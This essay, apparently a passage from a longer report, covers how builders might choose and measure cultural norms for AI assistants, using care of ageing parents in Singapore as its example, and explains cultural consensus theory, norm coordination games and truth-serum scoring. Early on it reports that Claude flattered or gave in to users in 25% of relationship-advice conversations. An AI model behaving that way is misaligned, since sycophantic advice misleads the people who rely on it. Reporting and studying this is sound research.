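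Care of parents does better on importance and use, though the evidence on use is indirect. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations and found that about 6% were requests for advice on what to do in the user's own life. Health and wellness made up 27% of those, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. A question about a nursing home could fall under health, relationships or finance, so the figures can't show how often people ask about ageing parents. AARP, an American organisation for older people, publishes sample questions for carers to put to a chatbot, including one about a 90-year-old father who lives alone, struggles to walk and dislikes being looked after.

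Groups differ on this subject. *A Review of Ethnicity, Culture, and Acculturation Among Asian Caregivers* reports that white Canadian carers had a weaker sense of duty to parents than Chinese Canadian carers and gave less financial help. Errors are also serious, partly because the assistant hears from only one member of the family. Anthropic found that Claude flattered or gave in to the user in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of advice conversations overall.

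Blasphemy is the hardest of the three to elicit. The nearest precedent, *Gods are watching and so what?*, asked people in 15 cultures to list what angers a local god. It chose gods that people believed to care about how humans treat one another, and the coded answers include acts such as hurting others. A builder who reused the prompt could therefore collect a list about theft and cruelty with little about irreverent speech. Asking for examples of blasphemy may require people to repeat the insults. In Pakistan, where insulting the Prophet Muhammad can carry the death penalty, few people who think the norm is too strict would say so to an interviewer.

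### Where the considerations conflict

The domains that members of a group agree on most firmly are often less important. A builder who looks for firm agreement, cheap interviews and replies that are easy to mark will pick table manners, which won't help a user with an ailing parent. Researchers do seem to favour convenience. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *CultureMINE*, surveyed more than 375 papers and found that builders of cultural datasets used methods grounded in social science less often than other methods. They see a trade-off between scale and convenience on one side and depth and precision on the other.

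Looking for cultural differences favours norms that are unfamiliar to outsiders. *ScopeBench* (2026) asked people from 49 countries for behaviour that their culture accepts or rejects but that outsiders might not know about. This is a sensible way to find what a model is likely to get wrong, but it will tend to miss norms such as "visit your mother", which matters in Singapore and would surprise no one elsewhere.

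High stakes make a good target more valuable and a bad one more harmful, so a builder can cite the danger of blasphemy as a reason either to specify its norms or to leave them unspecified. Agreement is also an unreliable criterion, because people are likely to agree more on a general question, like the ministry's on caring for parents, than on a concrete case.

It seems better to apply the six considerations in stages than to add them up. The work should not start unless informants can speak safely. Importance, likelihood of use and the seriousness of errors then help identify where a target would do most good, and difference from other groups helps determine whether a general standard would already be enough. Agreement comes last and affects the form of the target, which can contain an answer if members agree or require the assistant to describe the split if they don't. Anthropologists test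 for a shared answer statistically, with cultural consensus analysis. By this procedure, care of parents comes first in Singapore, table manners can wait, and blasphemy is ruled out wherever informants would be at risk.

### How the system's use changes the choice

The table's ranking is for a general assistant and could reverse for a different system. For an app that prepares executives for business dinners abroad, norms about table manners matter more than norms about parents. *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez, 2025) mainly argues that the relevant values depend on the system in this way. Builders usually take a culture's values from an existing survey and fit the system to them. Bravansky and colleagues propose that builders instead ask people which of their values bear on the particular system, because the same people may want different things from AI in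 different uses. They cite work showing that some marginalized communities place unexpected trust in medical AI and that attitudes to military AI differ sharply between countries.

They call alignment "bidirectional" because how people put a question to a system also affects which values it expresses. To show this, they ran a case study on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They took 72 two-option questions from a collection of international opinion surveys and told the model to respond as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. In one format it picked an option, and in another it reasoned first. In the third it wrote freely in one of ten settings, such as a radio interview or an editorial, and GPT-4 then judged which option the text favoured. They ran each question 100 times per country in each format.

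The score measures how closely the model's spread of answers matched the spread among real respondents, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Country | Picks an option | Reasons first | Writes freely | Free writing with no clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 29% |
| China | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 40% |
| Japan | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 31% |
| India | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 32% |

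Reasoning first gave the best match in all four countries, but the differences are small, and the confidence intervals of the three formats overlap within each country. For China, the interval is 0.55 to 0.66 for picking an option and 0.63 to 0.73 for reasoning first. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, especially since all three formats used the same questions, but they make the claim of "significant variation" seem too strong. The last column shows a clearer difference. When GPT-4o wrote freely, about a third of its texts took no classifiable side, compared with under 5% in the other formats. A survey-style test would miss this tendency, and free writing is closer to how an assistant answers a worried daughter.

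Bravansky and colleagues acknowledge that they used one cultural theory, one model and one task. They also varied the format of the question but not its subject matter, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people's relevant values differ between, say, therapy and education. That half of the argument rests on the studies they cite. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) add some support in *Co-Constructing Alignment*. They asked 12 academics to keep diaries of moments when a language model used as a research assistant responded in ways that did not fit. The values the participants saw at risk included research integrity, which a survey of national culture would be unlikely to cover. With only 12 participants, recruited through the researchers' own networks, the study can show that such values exist but not how common they are.

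In the Singaporean case, the definition of the domain should therefore include the system's use as well as the subject. A hospital's discharge tool needs norms about who in the family should hear the news first, while a chatbot on a nursing-home company's website needs norms about how hard it may press a hesitant son. A free list of children's duties would not produce the norms the chatbot needs.

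### Is it right to start narrow?

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, compare culture to a fractal, which shows new detail at every magnification. More data will therefore never describe a culture completely, and they want developers to define specific cultural contexts based on the intended use. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* gives another reason to keep domains separate: people may interpret the same value differently in each. Respect for a father may mean letting him eat first at dinner. When he can no longer manage the stairs, it may mean deferring to his wish to stay in his home or overruling it.

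Interviewing people about a narrow domain also takes little work. Twenty five-minute interviews take less than two hours in total, though collecting judgments on cases later takes much more. A narrow target is also easier to correct. If relatives in Singapore complain that the hospital's assistant gives bad warnings, the staff can trace the advice to a handful of norms and ask people about them again.

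A narrow domain may also be easier to check, though this is less certain. *CultureForest* bases each question on a small set of named norms, so a tester can see which one the model missed. Orlowski and colleagues doubt that such scores mean much, because a model could answer 90% of the questions correctly and still have no feel for the culture. Their objection is weaker when the target is used only to predict how relatives will react, since the hospital can compare the predictions with what the relatives do.

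The stronger objection is that norms in one domain depend on norms in others. *The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety* contrasts Western research, which tends to reduce the subject to a one-way duty to support ageing parents, with Chinese norms that run in both directions and extend to social structure and power. Survey statements like those in *Norwegian Biological Parents and Stepparents’ Attitudes Towards Family Obligations*, such as "Adult children should live close to their parents", are easy to score, but they would miss a Singaporean family's view that the son who will inherit the flat should take in his mother. A model aligned to a target for nursing homes that left out inheritance, marriage and religion could confidently give advice that any relative would recognise as wrong.

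Pile sorting can partly check whether the domain's boundary is in the right place. The researchers can add cards from neighbouring subjects, such as "leave the flat to the eldest son" or "look after the grandchildren". If people keep grouping these with the cards about caring for parents, the boundary is in the wrong place, or the target must at least require the model to ask about inheritance before advising. How much work a builder saves by starting small depends on a separate question, whether answers in one domain predict those in another.

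The other objection is about power. *Culture in the Code* (2026) accuses AI developers of imposing categories on communities that did not create them. In *AlignCultura* (2026), for instance, researchers had a language model assign each of about 30,000 prompts to whichever of nine domains in an existing taxonomy fitted best. Choosing the subject can settle much of the answer, even if the informants are interviewed fairly. A nursing-home company would commission norms on "choosing a good home", and a government short of care places might prefer "what children owe their parents" to "what the state owes the old".

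A narrow scope makes this worse because it leaves more out, although someone also has to decide what goes into a broad target. The builder can give up some of the power by free listing one step earlier, with a question such as "What do families here fall out over when a parent gets old?", and by publishing the subjects it then passed over. The hospital should ask the parents the same question. If 20 of them put loneliness and being left out of decisions much earlier in their lists than nursing homes, the hospital has picked a domain that suits its discharge desk better than its patients.

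## Finding what a group agrees on: cultural consensus theory

Once free lists and pile sorts have defined the domain, the hospital in Singapore can ask its informants specific questions, such as "Would relatives here criticise a daughter who moved her father into a nursing home while she could still look after him?" Some will say yes and some no, and the hospital has no answer key to check them against. A majority vote would give a nephew who has never thought about the matter as much weight as an aunt who has nursed two parents.

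Cultural consensus theory is a statistical method that uses only informants' replies to estimate the group's answers and how well each informant knows them. The estimated answers form a consensus key, the set that best represents what the group shares. Romney, Weller and Batchelder devised the method in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) for anthropologists, who often interview people about customs that no book records.

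The method assumes that people who know a subject agree with one another more than people who are guessing. If tennis players and non-players took a quiz about tennis, the players' answers would be much more alike. Romney and colleagues therefore infer how much people know from how much they agree. They cite the anthropologist J. S. Boster, who led Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name the variety of each manioc plant. Those who agreed most with other people also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again.

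### Three assumptions and a formula for agreement

Romney and colleagues make three assumptions:

- **Common truth:** one answer key applies to every informant.
- **Local independence:** informants answer separately, so their replies match only because both know the key or because of lucky guesses.
- **Homogeneity of items:** each informant has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question, so no question is harder than another.

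An informant's chance of knowing an answer is their competence, D, which runs from 0 to 1. An informant who doesn't know guesses at random among the L options. The probability of a correct answer is therefore:

D + (1 − D)/L

On yes/no questions, someone with a competence of 0.7 knows 70% of the answers and guesses half of the rest, so 85% are correct.

Nobody can observe this percentage without the key, but anyone can count how often two informants, i and j, give the same answer. They can match in three ways:

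| How the answers match | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both know the answer | D<sub>i</sub>D<sub>j</sub> |
| One knows it and the other guesses it | D<sub>i</sub>(1 − D<sub>j</sub>)/L + D<sub>j</sub>(1 − D<sub>i</sub>)/L |
| Both guess and pick the same option | (1 − D<sub>i</sub>)(1 − D<sub>j</sub>)/L |

These add up to the total probability of a match, M:

M = D<sub>i</sub>D<sub>j</sub> + (1 − D<sub>i</sub>D<sub>j</sub>)/L

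Rearranging gives:

(LM − 1)/(L − 1) = D<sub>i</sub>D<sub>j</sub>

The left side is the rate of agreement between two people, corrected for guessing, which for yes/no questions is 2M − 1. This corrected rate equals the product of their competences.

Romney and colleagues intend the method for shared beliefs and say that personal preferences need a different model. The hospital should therefore ask informants what they think their community expects, because some may know this better than others, whereas everyone knows their own opinion.

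### Recovering competence from the agreement table

Suppose three members of the group, A, B and C, answer 100 yes/no questions. A and B give the same answer to 71 of them, A and C to 57, and B and C to 56. The corrected rates of agreement are 0.42, 0.14 and 0.12. Multiplying A's two rates together and dividing by the rate for B and C leaves the square of A's competence:

(0.42 × 0.14)/0.12 = 0.49

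A's competence is therefore 0.7. The same steps, which don't require knowing any of the correct answers, give 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C.

With more people, there are more equations than unknowns. Twenty informants form 190 pairs, and no set of 20 competences will fit all 190 agreement rates exactly because of chance variation. Researchers therefore use factor analysis to look for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could account for the agreement rates. If the three assumptions hold, one factor should account for everything except noise, and each informant's loading on that factor (how strongly they are connected to it) is the estimate of their competence.

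This also tests whether the group has a single key. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the agreement the factor accounts for. Romney and colleagues ask that all loadings on the first factor be positive and that its eigenvalue be "several times" the second. Later researchers commonly required a ratio of at least three to one.

A group's answers can fail the test. Weller had asked people in a Guatemalan town to sort 27 diseases by whether they were contagious, and then by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" medicines. Many writers had described the hot-cold distinction as a shared belief across Latin America. For contagion, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%, and the average competence was 0.82. For hot and cold, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative loadings. Romney and colleagues repeated the analysis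 with only the 12 who had positive loadings and still found no single factor. They concluded that these informants had no coherent shared beliefs about which diseases needed which medicine. A builder who assumes that "Asian families" share a rule about nursing homes could use the same test to check whether they do.

### From competence to a consensus key

The next step is to weight the informants' answers by their competence. Suppose A and B, with competences of 0.7 and 0.6, say that relatives would criticise the daughter, and C, with 0.2, says they wouldn't. Their chances of answering correctly are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60. If the group's answer is yes, the probability of these three replies is 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.40, or 0.272. If the group's answer is no, the probability is 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.60, or 0.018. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now about 15 to 1 for yes, a probability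 of 0.94.

Each reply multiplies or divides the odds by (1 + D)/(1 − D), which is 5.7 for A, 4 for B and 1.5 for C. Someone who only guesses has a factor of 1 and doesn't affect the result. One informant with a competence of 0.9 has a factor of 19 and outweighs two with a competence of 0.5 each, whose factors of 3 multiply to 9.

To check the method against known answers, Romney and colleagues gave 41 students a general-knowledge test of 40 true-or-false questions. The competences estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the students' scores, and the consensus key was right on 39 questions. When they used only four of the students, two of whom knew little, the key was still right on 37. This is good evidence that the mathematics works when the assumptions roughly hold, but weaker evidence about norms, because a quiz question has a correct answer whatever the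 students believe.

Romney and colleagues also calculated the minimum number of informants needed for yes/no questions. To classify at least 95% of the questions with 99% confidence in each answer, a researcher needs 23 informants if their average competence is 0.5, 14 if it is 0.6, and 9 if it is 0.7. To classify 99% of the questions with 99.9% confidence, a researcher needs 16 informants at 0.7 and well over 30 at 0.5. They gave no figures for competence below 0.5 because the model probably doesn't apply to groups that agree less than that.

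Nine informants is very few compared with the hundreds that researchers usually want for psychological tests. The strict assumptions make this possible, because if everyone is known to have the same answer key, a researcher needs only a few people to work out what it is. A sample of nine would be a poor way to find out whether two of them have a different key.

### Testing language models against human consensus

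Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the idea to AI. They took World Values Survey answers from ten countries, divided the questions into 12 domains, and asked ten language models how someone from each country would answer. They used six wordings of the prompt, which gave 60 sets of model answers per country. Five of the countries have low ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five have high diversity (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States).

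Their estimator differs from the classical one at every step.

| Step | Romney and colleagues | Pothugunta and Lalor |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two respondents | Rate of matching answers, corrected for guessing | Correlation between their answers |
| Competence | Estimated chance of knowing an answer | Size of the loading on the first factor, ignoring its sign, divided by the group's 99th percentile |
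| Key | Most probable answer | Average answer, weighted by competence and rounded to the nearest option |

Correlations suit rating scales, but the other changes have drawbacks. Someone who consistently answers the opposite way from everyone else has a large negative loading, which Romney and colleagues would take as a warning that the model doesn't fit. Dropping the sign makes that person count as highly competent. Averaging can also produce an answer that nobody gave. If half a country picks 1 on a five-point scale and half picks 5, the key is 3. Pothugunta and Lalor acknowledge that averaging and rounding is a shortcut. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) develops a formal alternative for rating scales.

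Pothugunta and Lalor made one answer key from the human answers and another from the models' answers, and measured how often the two matched. They also compared how much of the variance the first factor explained in each set. A larger share for the models means that they agreed with one another more than people did.

| Domain | Countries | Keys match | Variance explained, models minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
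| Religious values | High diversity | 100% | +0.167 |
| Religious values | Low diversity | 80% | +0.176 |
| Happiness and well-being | High diversity | 44% | −0.031 |
| Happiness and well-being | Low diversity | 36% | −0.305 |
| Science and technology | High diversity | 36% | +0.202 |
| Science and technology | Low diversity | 48% | +0.150 |

On religious values, they find "consensus inflation", in which models give the same answers as people but agree with one another too much. On happiness in the low-diversity countries, they find a "consensus gap", in which models neither match the human answer key nor agree with one another as much as people do. On science and technology, they find a "heterogeneity gap", in which models agree with one another on answers that people don't share.

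The first pattern would matter for the Singaporean user, because an assistant could know the most common view of nursing homes and still imply that everyone holds it. However, the prompts may have caused some of the inflated agreement. They asked how "someone from" a country would answer, which encourages guessing the typical answer. Sixty people asked to guess the typical Japanese answer would probably also agree more than 60 Japanese people giving their own answers.

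The 60 sets of answers are also far from independent, since each model supplied six of them. Even different models may agree because they learned from the same text, as *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) notes in discussing panels of models used as raters.

The happiness result provides little evidence about norms. The survey items that Pothugunta and Lalor list for this domain cover how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, cash income or shelter, or felt unsafe at home from crime. The true answers differ between households, so there is no shared answer key, and going hungry last year does not make a Greek family less competent in Greek culture.

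Match rates are also hard to compare across domains because the questions use different scales. The science questions use a ten-point scale, on which two keys can easily differ by one point. The corruption questions, where the keys matched 80% to 88% of the time, use a four-point scale. The models include GPT-4o and several small open models, so newer ones may do better.

### Two keys in one sample

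The assumption most likely to fail in Singapore is that everyone shares one answer key. Suppose the hospital gives 100 yes/no questions to 30 people in their fifties and sixties and ten in their forties. Each person has a competence of 0.8 in their own generation's norms. The two generations' answer keys match on 90 questions and differ on the other ten, all about nursing homes.

Corrected agreement would average 0.64 within a generation and 0.51 between generations. Leaving aside chance variation, the first eigenvalue would be about 13 times the second, so the group would easily pass the three-to-one test. The younger members would seem slightly less competent than the older ones, at 0.70 against 0.79. The key would contain the older generation's answer to all ten questions about nursing homes, with a probability close to 1. A hospital that used the key to advise a 45-year-old on how friends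 of the same age would react would be wrong about nursing homes, the subject it set out to study.

Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, explain why this happens. When a sample contains several keys, the correlation between two people's answers is the product of three numbers: how closely each person follows their own key, and how similar the two keys are. If the keys are unrelated, the third number is zero and the groups appear as separate factors. If the keys are nearly the same, it is close to 1 and the correlation table looks like that of a single group. Anders and colleagues add that a small subgroup may also fail to appear as an extra factor.

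Field data show a similar pattern. For *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*, Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues (2009) asked 149 people 234 yes/no questions about bleeding after childbirth. The local women and traditional birth attendants passed the consensus test, with an eigenvalue ratio of 5.5 and an average competence of 0.59. Among the local women, 84% said that malevolent spirits could cause life-threatening bleeding, as did 78% of the traditional attendants. None of the 14 skilled attendants, such as doctors, nurses and midwives, said so.

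Sibley and colleagues had left the skilled attendants out of the main analysis and compared them separately. The attendants' answers differed significantly from the local women's on only 20 of the 234 questions. In a pooled sample, the attendants might well have passed for slightly unreliable members of a single culture, although they were right about something that can determine whether a mother survives. A consensus key records what a group believes, whether or not it is true, so a builder can use one to learn what a family will expect but should get medical facts elsewhere.

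### Dissenters and shared mistakes

The classical model assumes that anyone whose answer differs from the answer key guessed. Its competence score therefore measures conformity to the group's answers. A daughter may know what her aunts expect and think they are wrong. If the interviewer asks for her own opinion, she will seem incompetent and her answer will count for less. Asking her what she thinks her community would say reduces this problem.

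The probabilities attached to the key can also hide disagreement. Suppose 60 of 100 members say relatives would accept the nursing home, 40 say they wouldn't, and everyone has a competence of 0.5. Each reply changes the odds by a factor of 3, and the majority has 20 more replies, so the odds in favour of its answer are 3<sup>20</sup>, or more than three billion to one. These odds measure how likely the answer is to be in the key, assuming the group has only one key. Someone who read them as the level of support would think a divided group was unanimous.

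Sibley and colleagues guarded against this by also checking the raw replies. They counted a question as agreed only if it was at least 90% probable that more than two thirds of the population would answer it the same way. With 135 informants, at least 72% had to give the same answer. A builder could publish the percentage of informants who gave each answer beside the answer key.

Mistakes that most members share are harder to detect. The 41 students' key had one wrong answer, that an actor named Burton starred in *Spartacus*, because most of the students thought he did. Romney and colleagues concede that they can never fully guard against such errors. Similarly for norms, if all the members of a group believed that their neighbours disapproved of nursing homes when most of the neighbours didn't, a consensus key would record the false belief. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments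 by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) proposes an alternative that also uses people's predictions of how others will answer, and works on a single question.

Informants can also agree for reasons unrelated to the group's norms. If the hospital interviewed three sisters together, two of them might repeat what the eldest said, and the method would count one opinion three times. Interviewing them separately would prevent the copying, but they may still share a family view that their neighbours don't hold, so a wide mix of families matters more than a large number of interviews.

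Differences in difficulty between questions do less damage, at least to the answer key as a whole. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that the method still works when these differences are fairly large. But they advise against relying heavily on the answer to any one question, because they know of no way to prove that the question belongs to the same domain as the rest. This makes the method less useful to the hospital, which may care most about a single question, such as whether it is acceptable to move a parent who has refused to go.

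### Models with several keys

Newer versions of the theory no longer assume a single answer key. Anders and colleagues' model sorts informants into groups with different keys, and estimates how hard each question is and whether someone habitually uses one end of a scale. To choose the number of keys, the researcher fits the model with different numbers, generates artificial data from each fitted model, and keeps the smallest number that reproduces the eigenvalues of the real data. In simulations, the model could recover groups of only six members if they answered 30 questions. *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups*, by Anders, Alario and Batchelder, demonstrates CCTpack, a software package for running such analyses.

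Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, go further by letting the data determine the number of keys. They also criticize the classical theory for treating a culture as a lookup table, with a separate answer for each question, so that the key can't be used to predict answers to questions nobody asked. Their model estimates keys from numerical representations of what the questions are about, so it can predict answers to new questions.

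A year later, the same researchers looked for several keys in a national survey (Gürkan and Suchow, 2024, *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*). In it, 2,105 American adults answered 62 questions about AI, such as how responsible it is to let AI direct air traffic or answer emergency calls. The researchers found four keys, shared by groups of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. One of the smaller groups was consistently more positive about AI than the others, and another was consistently more negative. A single key for "American views of AI" would have mostly reflected the largest group. The survey dates from September 2021, so the content of the four keys may be out of date.

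These models still assign each person to only one key. A Singaporean could share the older generation's expectations about visiting and the younger generation's about nursing homes, and neither key would describe that person well. The models also group people by their answers, and these groups may not match any community that their members would recognise. If the hospital found two keys that cut across age, religion and income, it would know that Singaporeans follow two different norms but could not tell from a user's messages which one the user's relatives hold.

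## Asking people what others expect: survey and incentive methods

A consensus key can record a belief that everyone holds about their neighbours but that is false of most of them. To catch this mistake, the hospital in Singapore has to ask separately what people do, what they think is right, and what they believe others think. Philosophers and behavioural economists have developed methods for this, some of which pay respondents for careful or honest answers.

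### When a common practice is a norm

Much of this work builds on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms. In the version that *Diagnosing norms and norm change in rural Bangladesh* uses, a rule is a social norm if people prefer to follow it on condition that they believe that most people who matter to them follow it and that most of those people think they ought to. Besides asking for respondents' personal judgment, the hospital can therefore ask whether they hold each of these beliefs and whether their preference depends on them.

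| Term | Meaning | Question for a Singaporean informant |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical expectation | A belief about what others do | Do most families you know look after a frail parent at home? |
| Normative expectation | A belief about what others think one should do | Do most of them think a family should? |
| Conditional preference | A preference for following the rule only if others follow it and expect it | Would you still do it if most families used nursing homes and nobody minded? |

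A normative expectation is a perceived-community judgment. It can differ from both common practice and private opinion.

Suppose nearly every family in one neighbourhood moves a parent with advanced dementia into a nursing home, because nobody at home can keep the parent safe at night. Everyone expects this, but each family would do the same even if no other family did, and nobody would blame a daughter who cared for her parent at home. The practice is common, but it isn't a social norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives a similar example, brushing one's teeth in the morning. An assistant that learned only from what families do might wrongly tell the daughter that people think she should use a nursing home.

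Conversely, a norm can survive with little private support. Suppose most families privately think a nursing home is acceptable but believe others would condemn them for using one. They keep their parents at home and say nothing. Their neighbours see this and conclude that the families disapprove of nursing homes, so the norm persists. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would.

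Some philosophers would not call the rule in this second case a norm. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood require that a significant proportion of the group hold the attitude themselves, and that a significant proportion know this. A daughter can lose her relatives' goodwill under either definition, so the disagreement has limited practical importance for a builder. Bicchieri's definition has an advantage for predicting conduct. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014) reports that people's behaviour tracks what they think their group believes more reliably than it tracks their own beliefs.

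Bicchieri also distinguishes social norms from moral norms, which people feel bound to follow regardless of what others do. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying dues, but "the other soldiers did it" does not excuse killing prisoners. If the hospital's informants said that tricking a father into a nursing home would be wrong even if every family did it, they would be describing a moral norm.

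The conditional preference is the hardest part to measure, because people may not know what they would do if their neighbours acted or thought differently. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) uses child marriage to show how surveys, experiments and vignettes (short invented stories) can measure norms. The hospital could write four versions of a story about a woman named Mei and her frail father, in which Mei's neighbours either use nursing homes or don't, and either approve of them or don't. Each informant would read one version and predict what Mei does. If the predictions hardly differed between versions, informants would probably not believe that people choose home care because others expect it.

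### Paying people to match one another

Respondents have little reason to think hard about other people's views, and some will simply give their own. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), solve this with a coordination game, in which players win by making the same choice without consulting one another. It has four steps:

1. The researchers describe a situation and list the actions open to the person in it.
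2. Each respondent rates every action as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate.
3. The researchers pick one action at random and find its most common rating.
4. Everyone who gave that rating receives a bonus, which was $5 or $10 in the original study.

Krupka and Weber convert the four ratings to −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and average them. Suppose the hospital describes Mei, who works full time and whose father can no longer bathe himself, and 20 informants rate three things she might do.

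| Mei's action | Very inappropriate | Somewhat inappropriate | Somewhat appropriate | Very appropriate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires a live-in helper | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 0.67 |
| Uses a nursing home, and her father agrees | 2 | 9 | 7 | 2 | −0.03 |
| Uses a nursing home, and her father refuses | 13 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −0.70 |

If the hospital draws the second action, the nine people who chose "somewhat inappropriate" win. An informant who privately approves of the move but expects others to disapprove does best to rate it inappropriate. The father ends up in a nursing home in both of the last two rows, but the ratings differ greatly because norms apply to actions more than to outcomes. A target that labelled "nursing home" acceptable or unacceptable would therefore leave out what matters most to these informants. Keeping only the winning rating would also be a mistake, because nine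 of the 20 rated the second action appropriate to some degree.

Krupka and Weber tested the method on the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with a stranger who has no say. In the standard version, the decider starts with $10 and the stranger with nothing. In a "bully" version, both start with $5 and the decider can give or take, so the possible final amounts are the same as in the standard version. The 199 people who rated the actions never played the game.

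| Final amounts (decider, stranger) | Standard version | Average rating | Bully version | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | Give $0 | −0.80 | Take $5 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | Give $2 | −0.44 | Take $3 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Take $0 | 0.93 |

Raters judged taking more harshly than failing to give, especially when the decider took only part of the stranger's money. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted that more deciders would split the money equally in the bully version, and that those who didn't would be more likely to take everything. They then had 106 other people make the decision with real money. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 37% of deciders split the money equally in the bully version, against 17% in the standard version. Among those who kept more than half, 52% left the stranger with nothing in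 the bully version, against 40% in the standard version.

To estimate how much deciders cared about the norm, Krupka and Weber assumed that each action's appeal depends on the money it brings, π, and its average rating, N:

u = βπ + γN

The weights β and γ are the values that best fit people's choices. Moving from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate" raises N by 2, so it is worth 2γ/β dollars, or $5.66 with β = 0.656 and γ = 1.858. The estimate was almost the same, $5.68, for an earlier experiment by Weber and two other economists, but only $2.67 for one in which deciders divided $5. The dollar value people place on following a norm thus seems to depend on the stakes, and a builder could not use these figures to predict whether a daughter would give up a salary to avoid her aunts' disapproval.

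### Comparing private views with guesses about them

The two-step method that Bicchieri and Erte Xiao used in 2009 can show whether respondents are right about one another's opinions, which the coordination game can't do because it doesn't reveal private opinions. Researchers first ask people what they think one should do, then ask the same people to guess how others answered and pay them for accurate guesses. The gap between the real answers and the guesses measures how mistaken the group is about its own members' opinions.

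*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) used this design in Saudi Arabia, where husbands often had the final say on whether their wives worked. In October 2017, 500 married men aged 18 to 35 came to a hotel in Riyadh in groups of about 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the others in the room. The men answered anonymously on their phones whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others had said yes. The man with the closest guess in each group won a $20 gift card.

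87% of the men agreed, but on average they guessed that only 63% did, and 72% of them guessed too low. The results were similar in a national online survey of about 1,500 men, where 82% agreed and 92% underestimated how many did. Men who said they often discussed the subject with friends and relatives made much smaller errors, which suggests that the mistake persists because people avoid the topic.

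The average man in Riyadh still guessed that most people in the room supported women working. But the researchers later asked about neighbours in general, and men who had not seen the results guessed only 44% on average. Even the higher guess implies that more than a third of the room was opposed, which could be enough to deter a husband who worries about his reputation. In Bicchieri's account, people differ in how many others must expect something before they go along with it.

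Bursztyn and colleagues then showed a random half of the men how their group had really answered. Every man could choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that helps women find jobs.

| Outcome | Not shown the answers | Shown the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife applied for a job outside the home, 3 to 5 months later | 5.8% | 16.2% |
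| Wife had an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife employed outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Average guess at neighbours' support | 43.9% | 56.6% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one in employment. The later outcomes rely on husbands' reports, and about a quarter of the men did not take part in the follow-up. In a separate experiment, however, a survey company recorded whether about 300 women it was recruiting chose a day's work phoning from home or interviewing people in malls for 20% more pay. Telling women the national figure of 82% raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to 33%.

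The corrected figures probably worked by changing what people thought others would accept. Sign-ups rose from 21% to 34% among men who had guessed too low and did not rise among men who had guessed too high. But the difference between these two effects was not statistically significant, so some men may also have changed their own minds.

A later survey of students at King Saud University, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely reproduced the underestimation among both men and women, but found markedly different patterns on three questions about how women's work affects the family. The hospital should check for mistaken beliefs about others' views on each question separately, because Singaporeans might judge one another's views on nursing homes correctly and still be wrong about how many would forgive a son who rarely visits.

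### Prelec's truth serum

The two-step method pays for accurate guesses about others but gives no reward for honesty about one's own view. A respondent could claim to disapprove of nursing homes at no cost. In 2004, the behavioural scientist Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring rule, the Bayesian truth serum, that rewards honesty even though nobody can check the answers. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. For someone who gives answer k, the score is:

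log(f<sub>k</sub>/p<sub>k</sub>) + α Σ<sub>j</sub> f<sub>j</sub> log(q<sub>j</sub>/f<sub>j</sub>)

Here f is the share of the group that gave an answer, p is the geometric mean of the group's predictions of that share, q is the person's own prediction, and α is a positive number that sets how much predictions count. The first term is positive if the answer is more common than the group predicted. The second term is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

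Suppose 40 of 100 Singaporeans find a nursing home acceptable and predict that 45% of the group will agree with them. The other 60 find it unacceptable and predict that only 20% will call it acceptable. The geometric averages of the predictions are about 28% for "acceptable" and 69% for "unacceptable", which need not add up to 100%. Using natural logarithms, the first term is log(0.40/0.28), or about 0.37, for those who said "acceptable" and log(0.60/0.69), or about −0.14, for the others.

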